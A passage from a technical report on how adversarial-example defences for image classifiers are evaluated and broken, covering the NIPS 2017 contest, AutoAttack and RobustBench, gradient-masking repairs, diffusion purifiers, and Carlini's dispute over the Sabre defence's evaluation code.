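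The comparison also needs a strong attack. Pang and colleagues tried starting training with a weak attack and strengthening it over time. In one version, accuracy under 10-step PGD barely changed, from 53.6% to 53.2%, but accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 48.5% to 46.0%.

Evaluators can use the inventors' released weights instead of making their own version of a defence, but the result then applies to one trained network, which may not represent the method well. Pang and colleagues warned that ranking methods by their released models would underrate those whose inventors had chosen poor settings, as the results of retraining TRADES suggest. Wang and colleagues also point out that torchvision, a widely used source of trained networks, now offers newer and more robust weights for its ResNet family, so two papers that both attack its ResNet-50 may have attacked different networks.

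Missing or outdated code is another obstacle. *Landseer* (2026), a study of how defences combine, found no public code for defensive distillation and had trouble with a 2019 defence that needed an outdated version of Nvidia's software. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) identified 211 varied defence papers with public code, but its final collection contains only 40 reproducible repositories.

Shared collections let researchers do this maintenance once for everybody. Djilani and colleagues took their defended networks from RobustBench, a public collection and leaderboard, so nobody could accuse them of training weak targets. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) reimplements more than twenty low-compute forms of adversarial training in a single codebase, so that differences in code don't affect the ranking. DEEPSEC attempted the same, but it had shared bugs and settings that suited some methods better than others,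 which are risks in any common codebase.

Asking the inventors of a defence takes little effort and can reveal things that no paper mentions, as it did with distillation and ALP, but neither exchange gave outsiders anything to rerun. Inventors also have an incentive to believe that a successful attack used the wrong settings, so their objections are most useful when they name a setting that others can change and test.

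### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a contest for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, in which each team was responsible for its own code. Kurakin and colleagues describe three tracks. The final round had 91 attacks that had to cause any wrong answer, 65 attacks that had to produce a chosen wrong class, and 107 defences.

Teams submitted attack and defence programs, and the organisers ran every defence on the images from every attack. The 5,000 test images were new and secret, though teams had 1,000 others for practice. The organisers chose a budget for each batch of 100 images at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. They clipped every altered image to its budget, so an attack could not gain from a projection bug. Each program had 500 seconds per batch.

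The attackers could not see the defences' code, architecture or weights, and could not send them trial images. They had to build adversarial examples on their own models and hope that the examples would transfer to the defences. The winning attack ran ten steps against eight networks at once and took a median of 423 seconds per batch, so it had little time left for a longer search.

This arrangement largely solved the problem of weak copies, since every defence came from people who wanted it to win, but it could not ensure that the defences were good. An attack's score was its average success rate over all the defences, so weak defences raised it. The winning attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average, but only 13.6% of the time against the defence that resisted it best.

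Average accuracy also made the defences look stronger than they were. The winner, a network that removes suspected adversarial noise from an image before classifying it, averaged 95.3% but scored only 11.8% against its most effective attacker. The best worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that finished 24th. Secrecy may have helped the other defences. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) released the weights of one of the organisers' baselines after the first round, which let teams attack it directly while preparing their entries. In the final, that baseline averaged 77.3%, with a worst case of 1.9%.

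The contest did give later researchers better defences to test their attacks on. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested a new attack on the top three defences and three official baselines, and reported an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for the contest's winning attack.

But the contest measured only how well the defences withstood attackers who couldn't inspect them. Athalye and Carlini (2018) later attacked the winning team's denoising method with full access to it, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. Using existing techniques, they reduced its accuracy to 0% at 4/255, the smallest budget in the contest.

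## AutoAttack: a standard set of attacks and its limits

The people running the tests chose the ten-step attack that made ALP look robust and the softmax gradients that failed against distillation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove such choices. They noticed that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines often evaluated their defences badly, and blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each new defence. They proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, for which the user supplies only the model, the images and the perturbation budget.

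Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of APGD, whose library implementations scored very differently in AttackBench. The other two, FAB and Square, use different search methods.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout. Croce and Hein found that with most fixed step sizes the loss levelled off after a few steps, so running the attack longer helped little. APGD starts with large steps to explore the allowed perturbations and shortens them when progress slows.

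1. Begin with a step size of 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole budget at once.
2. Move by three quarters of the usual PGD step plus a quarter of the previous movement, which stops the search from turning too sharply.
3. Keep a copy of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left it unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since.
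5. After halving, return to the best point and continue from there.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. They are fixed fractions of the run, so an attack with 1,000 steps takes 220 before it can reduce its step size. The only remaining setting is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100. APGD also returns the best point it finds rather than the last, which avoids a fault that Pintor and colleagues found in four libraries.

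Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. The most successful version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. Changing to the new loss described next made more difference, lowering these figures to 50.47% for PGD and 48.53% for APGD.

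### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit, so the loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

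Suppose the right class has a logit of 5 and the two wrong classes have 3 and 1. The DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, the loss is −200/400, which is still −0.5, and its gradient is unchanged. Cross-entropy would fail on the enlarged logits, as it did on distilled networks. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't affect DLR either, because the constant cancels in both differences.

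Carlini and Wagner's margin loss also avoids the exponential, but it grows with the logits, so rescaling them to an extreme degree could in principle still cause numerical problems. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR that aims at nine wrong classes in turn and replaces z_π3 in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without that change, an attack aimed at the third-ranked class would have the same difference in the numerator and denominator, and the loss would stay at −1. The nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only the nine highest-scoring of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet.

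### FAB and Square

FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the model err. At each step it treats the boundary between the right class and a target class as flat and moves the input towards it. The attack succeeds if the change is within the perturbation budget. FAB uses gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax does not stop it.

Square uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, runs the model, and keeps the change if the scores move in the attacker's favour. It makes up to 5,000 such queries per image. Rounding and vanishing gradients don't hinder it, but it is usually weaker than the other three attacks on a network with good gradients. The whole set takes up to 1,900 gradient steps per image in addition to these queries.

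### Combining results image by image

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks fools the model on it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called this method attack bundling and explained that papers often understated the worst case by listing an error rate for each attack and reporting the highest. If three attacks each fool the model on a different 30% of the images, the highest single error rate is 30%, but an attacker who tries all three on every image succeeds on 90%.

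Goodfellow's extreme example has n images and n attacks, and each attack fools the model on exactly one image, which all the other attacks miss. Each attack alone gives an error rate of 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, but the combined rate is 100%. PGD with restarts already combines results this way, counting an image as broken if any restart succeeds. Bundling attacks can also save computation, because later attacks can skip the images that earlier ones have broken.

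The method assumes that the attacker can test several altered images before using one, which real attackers sometimes can't do. If the model is randomized, an image that succeeds in testing may fail when used. For such models, Goodfellow suggested choosing the altered image that works best on average over several runs.

In Croce and Hein's main results, combining the attacks lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points more than the best single attack did, so the attacks must have broken mostly the same images. Using a variety of attacks was more useful as a safeguard in case any one of them failed. The table gives accuracy on five CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of about 8/255.

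| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Control of neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Replacement for cross-entropy in training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
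| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

FAB found no adversarial examples for k-winners-take-all, whose accuracy was 79.28% both under FAB and on unaltered images. APGD with cross-entropy did almost as badly on the second and third networks. Only APGD with DLR was always within 12 points of the best single attack.

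### The re-evaluation of published models

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The median drop was about 4 points, but it was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. Accuracy also fell in all nine tests of models with a random component, and by more than 10 points in seven of them. Croce and Hein modified AutoAttack for the models with a random component. For example, they left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail.

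In the one exception, accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original test. That test had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradients per image, so a thorough evaluation was possible before AutoAttack but took much more computation.

Some of the small drops may arise only because several papers had tested a subset of the images. The sample may also make defences look more robust than a random sample would, since some researchers did not reply or could not supply a model or code. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

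### RobustBench and its restrictions

AutoAttack is the standard test of RobustBench, the leaderboard from which Djilani and colleagues took their networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, explain that they run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the developers of each defence. They accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

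- The gradient with respect to the image must not be zero in general. Rounding, for example, would make three of the four attacks useless.
- The model must give the same answer every time. Randomness makes gradients noisy and makes it less clear what robust accuracy means.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image, because computing gradients through one is difficult or very expensive.

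Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules, unless they come with a proof of robustness, often only hinder gradient-based attacks. After Square did much better than the gradient-based attacks on k-winners-take-all, they made AutoAttack warn the user whenever Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other three attacks have finished. Running Square on k-winners-take-all from 30 starting points instead of one cut accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

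In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 99 entries. The leader, at 73.71%, was the large adversarially trained network mentioned earlier, which used 300 million synthetic images in training. MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, came second at 73.10%, and a smaller network from the leader's developers came third at 71.59%. The network of Mądry and colleagues was 79th, at 44.04%.

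### Repairs for unusable gradients

The restrictions exclude several kinds of defence that had previously caused standard attacks to give misleading results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

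One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does any other brightness between 0.60 and 0.70. The encoding's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as with rounding.

The first repair, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence to get the model's output but uses a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. The simplest example is the attack on the rounding defence described earlier. For thermometer encoding, the stand-in can be a digit that rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The encoding's inventors had measured 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% at the same budget. The forward pass still has to use the real defence. Using the stand-in for both passes was many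 times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend.

Their second repair deals with randomness. If a defence shifts or resizes each image at random, a gradient computed for one draw may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws:

∇ₓ E_r[ f_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) Σ_i ∇ₓ f_{r_i}(x)

Here f_r is the model with random draw r. Averaging 20 independent draws reduces the random error by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20, but makes each step take 20 times as much computation. Croce and Hein used 20 draws for their random models.

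Both repairs require judgement. Somebody has to notice which component spoils the gradient and find a stand-in close enough to be useful.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, using only known techniques. Researchers who proposed defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

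The successful attacks were simpler than the inventors' own, but they differed from one another. Some defences failed against an attack on just one or two of their many components. Others had been tested with attacks that maximised a loss whose highest point was not an adversarial example, so even a perfect search would have failed. Against several defences that detect adversarial examples, Tramèr and colleagues altered the original image until the network's internal signals matched those produced by an image from another class.

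No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", a claim that researchers have since tested with AI agents. The developers of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the sample doesn't show how often published defences fail.

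Two of the thirteen defences also appear in the table of AutoAttack results above. AutoAttack, without any adaptation, reduced the accuracy of a network trained with the replacement for cross-entropy to 0%. But it left a network defended with k-winners-take-all at 18.50%, while an adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

### How often the standard test is wrong

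RobustBench's organisers don't dispute the value of adaptive attacks, but they say on the benchmark's website that these attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. They say a standard test can be accurate if the benchmark restricts the models it accepts. Croce and colleagues consider AutoAttack reliable for most models that meet these restrictions. They also invite others to submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

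The April 2026 leaderboard mostly supports them. Other attacks had beaten AutoAttack on 16 of the 99 entries, but by less than 0.4 points on 12 of them. Of the remaining four, one was k-winners-take-all and the other three were existing adversarially trained networks to which developers had added an unusual component. Two of these use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. The third has a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation.

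| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the fourth-placed network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack alone, each component seems to improve robustness by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Under the best known attacks, all three modified networks are less robust than the originals. APGD with BPDA was enough to show this for MeanSparse, as was a transfer attack from the original network for the neural ODE. The leaderboard marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE entry but not for the MeanSparse entries, so the result can be off by three points without triggering the automatic warning.

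There may be more such errors, because many of the other entries may never have been tested with an attack designed for them. The restrictions can't exclude all gradient masking either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe masking in fully differentiable networks.

### Diffusion purifiers

AutoAttack has been least reliable on defences outside the restrictions, but researchers have used it on them anyway. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced a diffusion purifier called DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it in many small steps, in the hope of removing the adversarial change too. The paper tested DiffPure with AutoAttack and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Square alone was less effective than the full set of attacks, which the paper presented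 as evidence that DiffPure did not mask gradients.

Computing an exact gradient through the whole purification seemed to need too much memory, so DiffPure's developers approximated it numerically. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead took gradients through a purification with fewer steps. For PGD with EOT, this change alone cut accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. AutoAttack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.60%, almost 17 points higher.

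BPDA left robust accuracy at 81.45%. Many developers of purifiers had treated it as the strongest adaptive attack. BPDA was invented to adapt attacks to particular defences, but they used it as a fixed test, the kind of reuse that Tramèr and colleagues had warned about.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computes the exact gradient with less memory by saving the image after each purification step and recomputing the steps one at a time during the backward pass. Its attack, APGD with EOT, reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 42.75%. Because this attack still used APGD, the APGD step-size rule probably doesn't explain why purifiers had withstood earlier attacks. Inexact gradients are a likelier explanation.

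Du and colleagues also found an error in the other direction. *DiffAttack* (2023), which presents an attack on purifiers, reported 46.88% accuracy. When Du and colleagues ran the attack and judged each altered image over 50 purifications, they measured 61.57%. Some of the attack's original successes were probably due to chance, as with the random defences discussed earlier.

Developers of defences have begun to change their tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses PGD with EOT to test a new purifier, but keeps AutoAttack for comparisons with adversarial training. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested defences for an AI agent that chooses products on web pages. They first used attacks computed without the defence, then attacks computed through it. Accuracy was lower under the second set of attacks, falling from 40.0% to 8.3% for JPEG compression and from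 87.5% to 57.5% for a diffusion purifier. The ranking stayed the same, but Lin and colleagues treat the purifier's 57.5% only as an upper bound on its robustness.

### Fixed attacks on privacy

Research on model inversion has had the same problem. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a trained model tries to reconstruct images of the people in its training data. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found that researchers often tested privacy defences with one attack at its published settings. Smith et al. replaced the attack's loss with one of two alternatives and increased its learning rate tenfold.

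On a collection of celebrity faces, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 under the new settings. It rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for a defence called NegLS and from 47.4% to 63.1% for another called RoLSS. NegLS had looked far more private than RoLSS under the old settings but leaked slightly more under the new ones.

This is strong evidence against relying on one fixed attack, but weaker evidence against standard tests in general. Smith and colleagues tried the same few changes on every model, although the NegLS defence had inspired one of the two losses. A standard set with both losses and the higher learning rate would have exposed most of the extra leakage without anyone having to study each defence individually, much as AutoAttack did for image classifiers.

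### A bug in an adaptive attack

An attack written for one defence can have bugs that no one else has had a chance to find. In 2024, a team including Carlini and Tramèr attacked a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines a network's internal signals at several noisy image resolutions. Their first report was wrong because a bug made the changes to the images ten times larger than the budget allowed. In the corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), the adaptive attack stayed within the budget of 8/255 and cut accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

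## Sabre: a defence whose evaluation turned on single lines of code

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini found a bug in the evaluation of Sabre, a defence that Diallo and Patras (2024) had presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The bug made Sabre look stronger than it was, whereas the bug in the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere had made that defence look weaker. Carlini changed one line of the Sabre code, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Diallo and Patras responded with new versions of the code, and the argument shifted to which version should count as Sabre.

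Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, cleans an image before it reaches a classifier. An adaptive spectral filter first separates the gradual changes across the image, such as large shapes, from the rapid ones, such as fine texture and noise, and weakens some of them. A neural network then rebuilds an image from what remains. The cleaning is meant to remove the adversarial change while keeping the features needed for classification. Diallo and Patras claimed that this works even against an attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters.

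The design resembles a diffusion purifier, and both are hard to test because the attacker needs a gradient through the cleaning step as well as the classifier.

### Two impossible results

The published results already showed that the attack had failed, according to Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. One graph gave Sabre more than 60% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.5. As noted earlier, that budget is enough to turn every image the same grey, so no classifier of ten digits can score above about 10%. (The exact limit is slightly higher, because the most common digit makes up 11% of the test set.)

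The formula from the start of the report, M = R + (1 − q)(A − R), shows roughly how weak the attack was. True robust accuracy R is at most about 11% here, and accuracy without an attack, A, is at most 100%. For measured accuracy M to exceed 60%, the find rate q must be below about 45%. So regardless of how Sabre works, the attack missed more than half of the images it could have broken.

In another comparison, the paper reported 83% accuracy for Sabre without an attack and 94% with one. If both figures come from the same images, the classifier must have got at least 11 in every 100 wrong without the attack and right with it. Diallo and Patras explained that Sabre removes noise from its inputs, which makes the classifier more accurate.

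The 94% is not a valid measure of robustness, even if that is a fair account of what happened inside the model. Carlini pointed out that an "attack" that returns its input unchanged would have been stronger than the ones in the paper, because it would have reduced accuracy to 83%.

### A stand-in gradient where the real one worked

The cause was a misuse of BPDA, the repair that substitutes a stand-in's gradient for an unusable one. Sabre's evaluation code put a BPDA wrapper around the whole cleaning step. It gave the wrapper no stand-in function, which normally means that the gradient treats the component as leaving the image unchanged. In simplified form, the code did this:

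```
cleaned = clean(image)
loss    = classifier_loss(cleaned, label)
g       = gradient of loss with respect to cleaned

with the wrapper:     direction = g
without the wrapper:  direction = g carried back through clean()
```

Treating a component as if it did nothing is reasonable for fine rounding, but not for a filter followed by a neural network, because the two are meant to alter the image.

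In an invented example with two pixels, this error keeps the attack from making any progress. Suppose the cleaning step replaces both pixels with their average, which is about the simplest spectral filter. Brightening the first cleaned pixel raises the loss at a rate of 3, while brightening the second lowers it at a rate of 1. With the wrapper, PGD receives the gradient (3, −1), so it brightens the first pixel by α and darkens the second by α. The average stays the same, so the classifier receives the same cleaned image, and PGD makes the same change at the next step.

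Backpropagating through the averaging gives both pixels a gradient of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. PGD then brightens both, so the average rises by α and the loss rises by about 2α. In this example, each wrapped step instead uses the budget on a change that the filter removes, so taking more steps or changing the step size would not help.

The gradients in distilled networks had shrunk to zero, which is easy to notice. With Sabre, the attack receives gradients of ordinary size that point in the wrong direction, so checking only that they weren't zero would have missed the problem.

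Carlini deleted the wrapper and left the rest of the original attack code unchanged. The software could compute the gradient of the cleaning step without it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that this change reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

By the strict definition, this was a weak attack implementation rather than a sound attack unsuited to the defence. Standard attack code with the true gradient was enough, and the special technique for difficult defences invalidated the test. The developers of diffusion purifiers had made a similar mistake by relying on BPDA as their strongest test.

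### A rounding step that the paper had not described

When Carlini told Diallo and Patras about the bug, they replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version. Carlini accepted that research code can be buggy, especially code tidied up for release. But he objected that, as well as correcting mistakes, the new version included a component that the paper had never mentioned.

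The component rounds pixel values to a precision that depends on a setting called eps, presumably the attacker's budget. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the code rounds to whole numbers when eps is 0.08 or more, and to one decimal place when it is smaller.

At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, every pixel therefore becomes either black or white. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.3, it is rounded back to 0, and a white pixel lowered to 0.7 is rounded back to 1. The attacker can change the rounded value only of pixels that started between about 0.2 and 0.8. Since handwritten digits are mostly pure black and white, this rounding might protect an MNIST classifier fairly well without any filter or neural network.

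On colour photographs, however, rounding can enlarge the attacker's change. At a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the code rounds to one decimal place, so the boundaries between levels are 0.1 apart. If brightness is spread evenly, about 63% of pixel values lie within 0.031 of a boundary, and an attacker can push each of them across it. After rounding, such a value changes by 0.1, more than three times the budget.

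Rounding also spoils the gradient, and this time the evaluation code didn't have a BPDA wrapper where it needed one. The code called a function named `diff_round`, which suggests a smooth version of rounding with a derivative. But any smooth function that stays close to true rounding has to be nearly flat between its jumps, so the gradient nearly vanishes there. Carlini put a wrapper around this function alone:

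```
rounded = round(image)

before:  gradient passes through the near-flat rounding function
after:   gradient treats rounding as if rounded = image
```

According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, this reduced robust accuracy below baseline levels. The baseline in Sabre's own MNIST graph was a model with no defence.

Carlini broke Sabre's original code by removing a BPDA wrapper and the revised code by adding one. No fixed rule about using BPDA would have worked for both versions. The evaluator has to check whether each component's own gradient is usable and, if it isn't, whether the substitute is close to what the component does.

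### Six weeks of waiting and a third version

Diallo and Patras responded to the attack on the rounding by saying that this fix was also incomplete and needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. That fits the arithmetic above, which suggests that rounding should help much less on photographs than on digits.

Carlini had sent them the attack in late March 2024. By his account, he emailed them six times over the next six weeks asking for the adjusted code, a description of the change, or the place in the paper that described it, but received none of these. He then contacted the conference's programme chairs, but learned nothing new from several exchanges with them. On 6 May, two weeks before the conference, he published his paper and a post about the dispute.

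The new code arrived in late May, after the conference date. It differed from the previous version by about 300 lines, and Carlini wrote that the Sabre paper did not document these changes either. He commented out a single line during the attack, which broke this version and brought robust accuracy back to 0%. He added the result to the second version of his own paper, which he revised again on 1 July.

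Diallo and Patras argued that the extra components could be left out of the paper because they weren't fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Space is limited in most papers. Weight decay, for example, often gets only a brief mention in descriptions of adversarial training, although it can change robust accuracy by almost six points.

Carlini answered that their two positions conflict. If the rounding is not necessary, Sabre should be robust without it, and the first attack showed that it wasn't. If the rounding is necessary, the paper should have described it.

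The published claim is hard to defend. Diallo and Patras could say that the code that produced their figures included the rounding, and that they left it out of the released code by accident. This would explain why the first release failed, but it would also mean that the paper's description of the defence omitted something important. It still wouldn't explain the graph, because the limit of about 10% at ε = 0.5 applies to every classifier, with or without rounding.

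### Which version a robustness claim belongs to

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the code and trained weights that were attacked to measure it. By late May 2024, the name Sabre could refer to at least four things: the defence as the paper describes it, the first public code, the code with rounding, and the code with 300 lines of further changes. The figures in the published paper (pages 2901 to 2919 of the conference proceedings) don't apply to a later version merely because it has the same name.

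It is reasonable to change a defence after somebody breaks it, and the patched version could be robust. But it is a new defence, and its robustness has not been measured. Rerunning the attack that prompted the patch gives only weak evidence, because the developers designed the change with that attack in mind. The new version needs a new adaptive attack by somebody who has read the new code.

The eps setting, which controls how coarsely Sabre rounds, makes even a single version of the defence harder to define. A defender has to choose eps before knowing what an attacker will do. If an evaluator instead resets eps to match each budget on a graph, every point on the curve describes a slightly different defence, so the curve doesn't show how any fixed setting would hold up against an attacker who chose the budget afterwards.

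In the similar dispute over adversarial logit pairing, outside researchers could not test the network behind the reported figures because Kannan and colleagues had not released it. Sabre's code was public, so Carlini could locate each fault exactly and publish corrections that anyone could rerun. Releasing code makes researchers easier to refute, which discourages release, but without the code readers could not have checked either side's claims about Sabre.

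Public code alone doesn't show which version of a defence was tested. To show that, researchers need to deposit a dated copy of the exact code, the trained weights and the script behind each reported figure when they publish. If Diallo and Patras had done this, anybody could have checked whether the defence included the rounding when they measured the 94%.

Carlini could compare the versions of Sabre line by line, but this is harder with commercial language models, which outsiders usually reach through a company's servers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, which Carlini co-wrote, that companies update many of these models silently, so researchers can't tell which version they are testing.

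### What the reviewers could have caught

Conference reviewers have little time and seldom run a paper's code, so they could hardly have been expected to find a misplaced wrapper. But a reader can spot the two impossible results in the published graphs without any computation. Years earlier, Carlini and colleagues had also published the limit at ε = 0.5.

Carlini found a worse example in a paper from the previous year's conference, which reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time with a perturbation budget of 2.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. A budget of 1 lets an attacker replace any image with any other. The same paper claimed that its classifier withstood an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image, which on MNIST contains nearly the whole digit.

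Carlini picked these two papers because they were wrong, so they don't show how often the conference's reviewers miss such errors. They do show that reviewers missed them two years running at one of the leading venues in computer security. He wrote that he felt bad about criticising volunteers, and that several people he respected had tried to talk him out of publishing the post. He guessed that the errors got through because reviewers don't realise how hard the problem is. A referee who received a claimed proof that P = NP, a famous problem in computer science, would call in an expert even if they couldn't find the mistake, but a claim to have solved adversarial examples doesn't make reviewers as suspicious.

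Correcting errors after publication depended heavily on Carlini, who had by then broken more than 30 published defences. He was surprised that so few others were trying, since he thought hundreds of people had the skills. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defence from a top security conference before he did.

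## Tests that show whether an attack is too weak

Readers could tell that the attack on Sabre had failed at ε = 0.5 because they already knew that no classifier can do better than guess there. Several tests use the same idea. The formula M = R + (1 − q)(A − R) rearranges to

q = (A − M) / (A − R)

An evaluator can calculate the find rate q from accuracy without an attack, A, measured robust accuracy, M, and true robust accuracy, R. A and M are easy to obtain, but nobody knows R at the budget they care about. The evaluator can instead run the same attack where R is certain to be zero, such as with an unlimited budget or on a model deliberately made vulnerable. An attack that misses adversarial examples there may well miss them in the real evaluation too. An evaluator can also monitor the attack while it runs for signs that the search has broken down.

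### Sanity checks

Carlini and colleagues recommended several checks that need little more than the attack the evaluator already has. The simplest is to raise the budget and see whether the attack succeeds more often, as a sound attack should. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy without an attack, 40% under an attack at 4/255 and 50% under the same attack at 8/255. The adversarial examples found at 4/255 are still valid at 8/255, so R at 8/255 is at most 40%, and the attack at that budget found at most 80% of the breakable images. A steady fall in accuracy proves much less, because an attack that misses half of the breakable images at every budget can produce the same pattern.

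An attack with no limit on the perturbation should succeed on every image, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. R is then zero and q = 1 − M/A. If accuracy is 90% without an attack and 9% under an unlimited one, the attack has a find rate of 90%. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the graph of accuracy against budget until accuracy reaches zero. This find rate applies only to the unlimited budget. An attack can pass this check and still do badly at the budget of interest, because adversarial examples are plentiful when the attacker may change anything but can be rare within 8/255.

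Attacks that use gradients should also do at least as well as attacks that don't, because an attacker who has the gradients is free to ignore them. If a gradient-free attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues suggest making this comparison image by image, since two attacks can have the same average success rate but succeed on different images. They also propose trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If this finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, PGD could do better. The comparison works poorly on models with a random component, because the gradient-free attacks of the time also failed on them.

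Other checks disable part of the defence. If a defence uses randomness, the evaluator can fix the random draw, and the attack should then succeed. If it still fails, the attack is probably flawed. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a newly written attack on defences already known to be broken, or on models built to be insecure.

They also warned that the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good evaluation. An ineffective defence could pass them all, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences then known, did not pass every one.

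### A noisy network that passes the checks

There is a known case of a defence that passed such checks but masked its gradients. Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs of gradient masking in 2018, which largely overlap with the checks above:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Unlimited attacks fall short of 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples.
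- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

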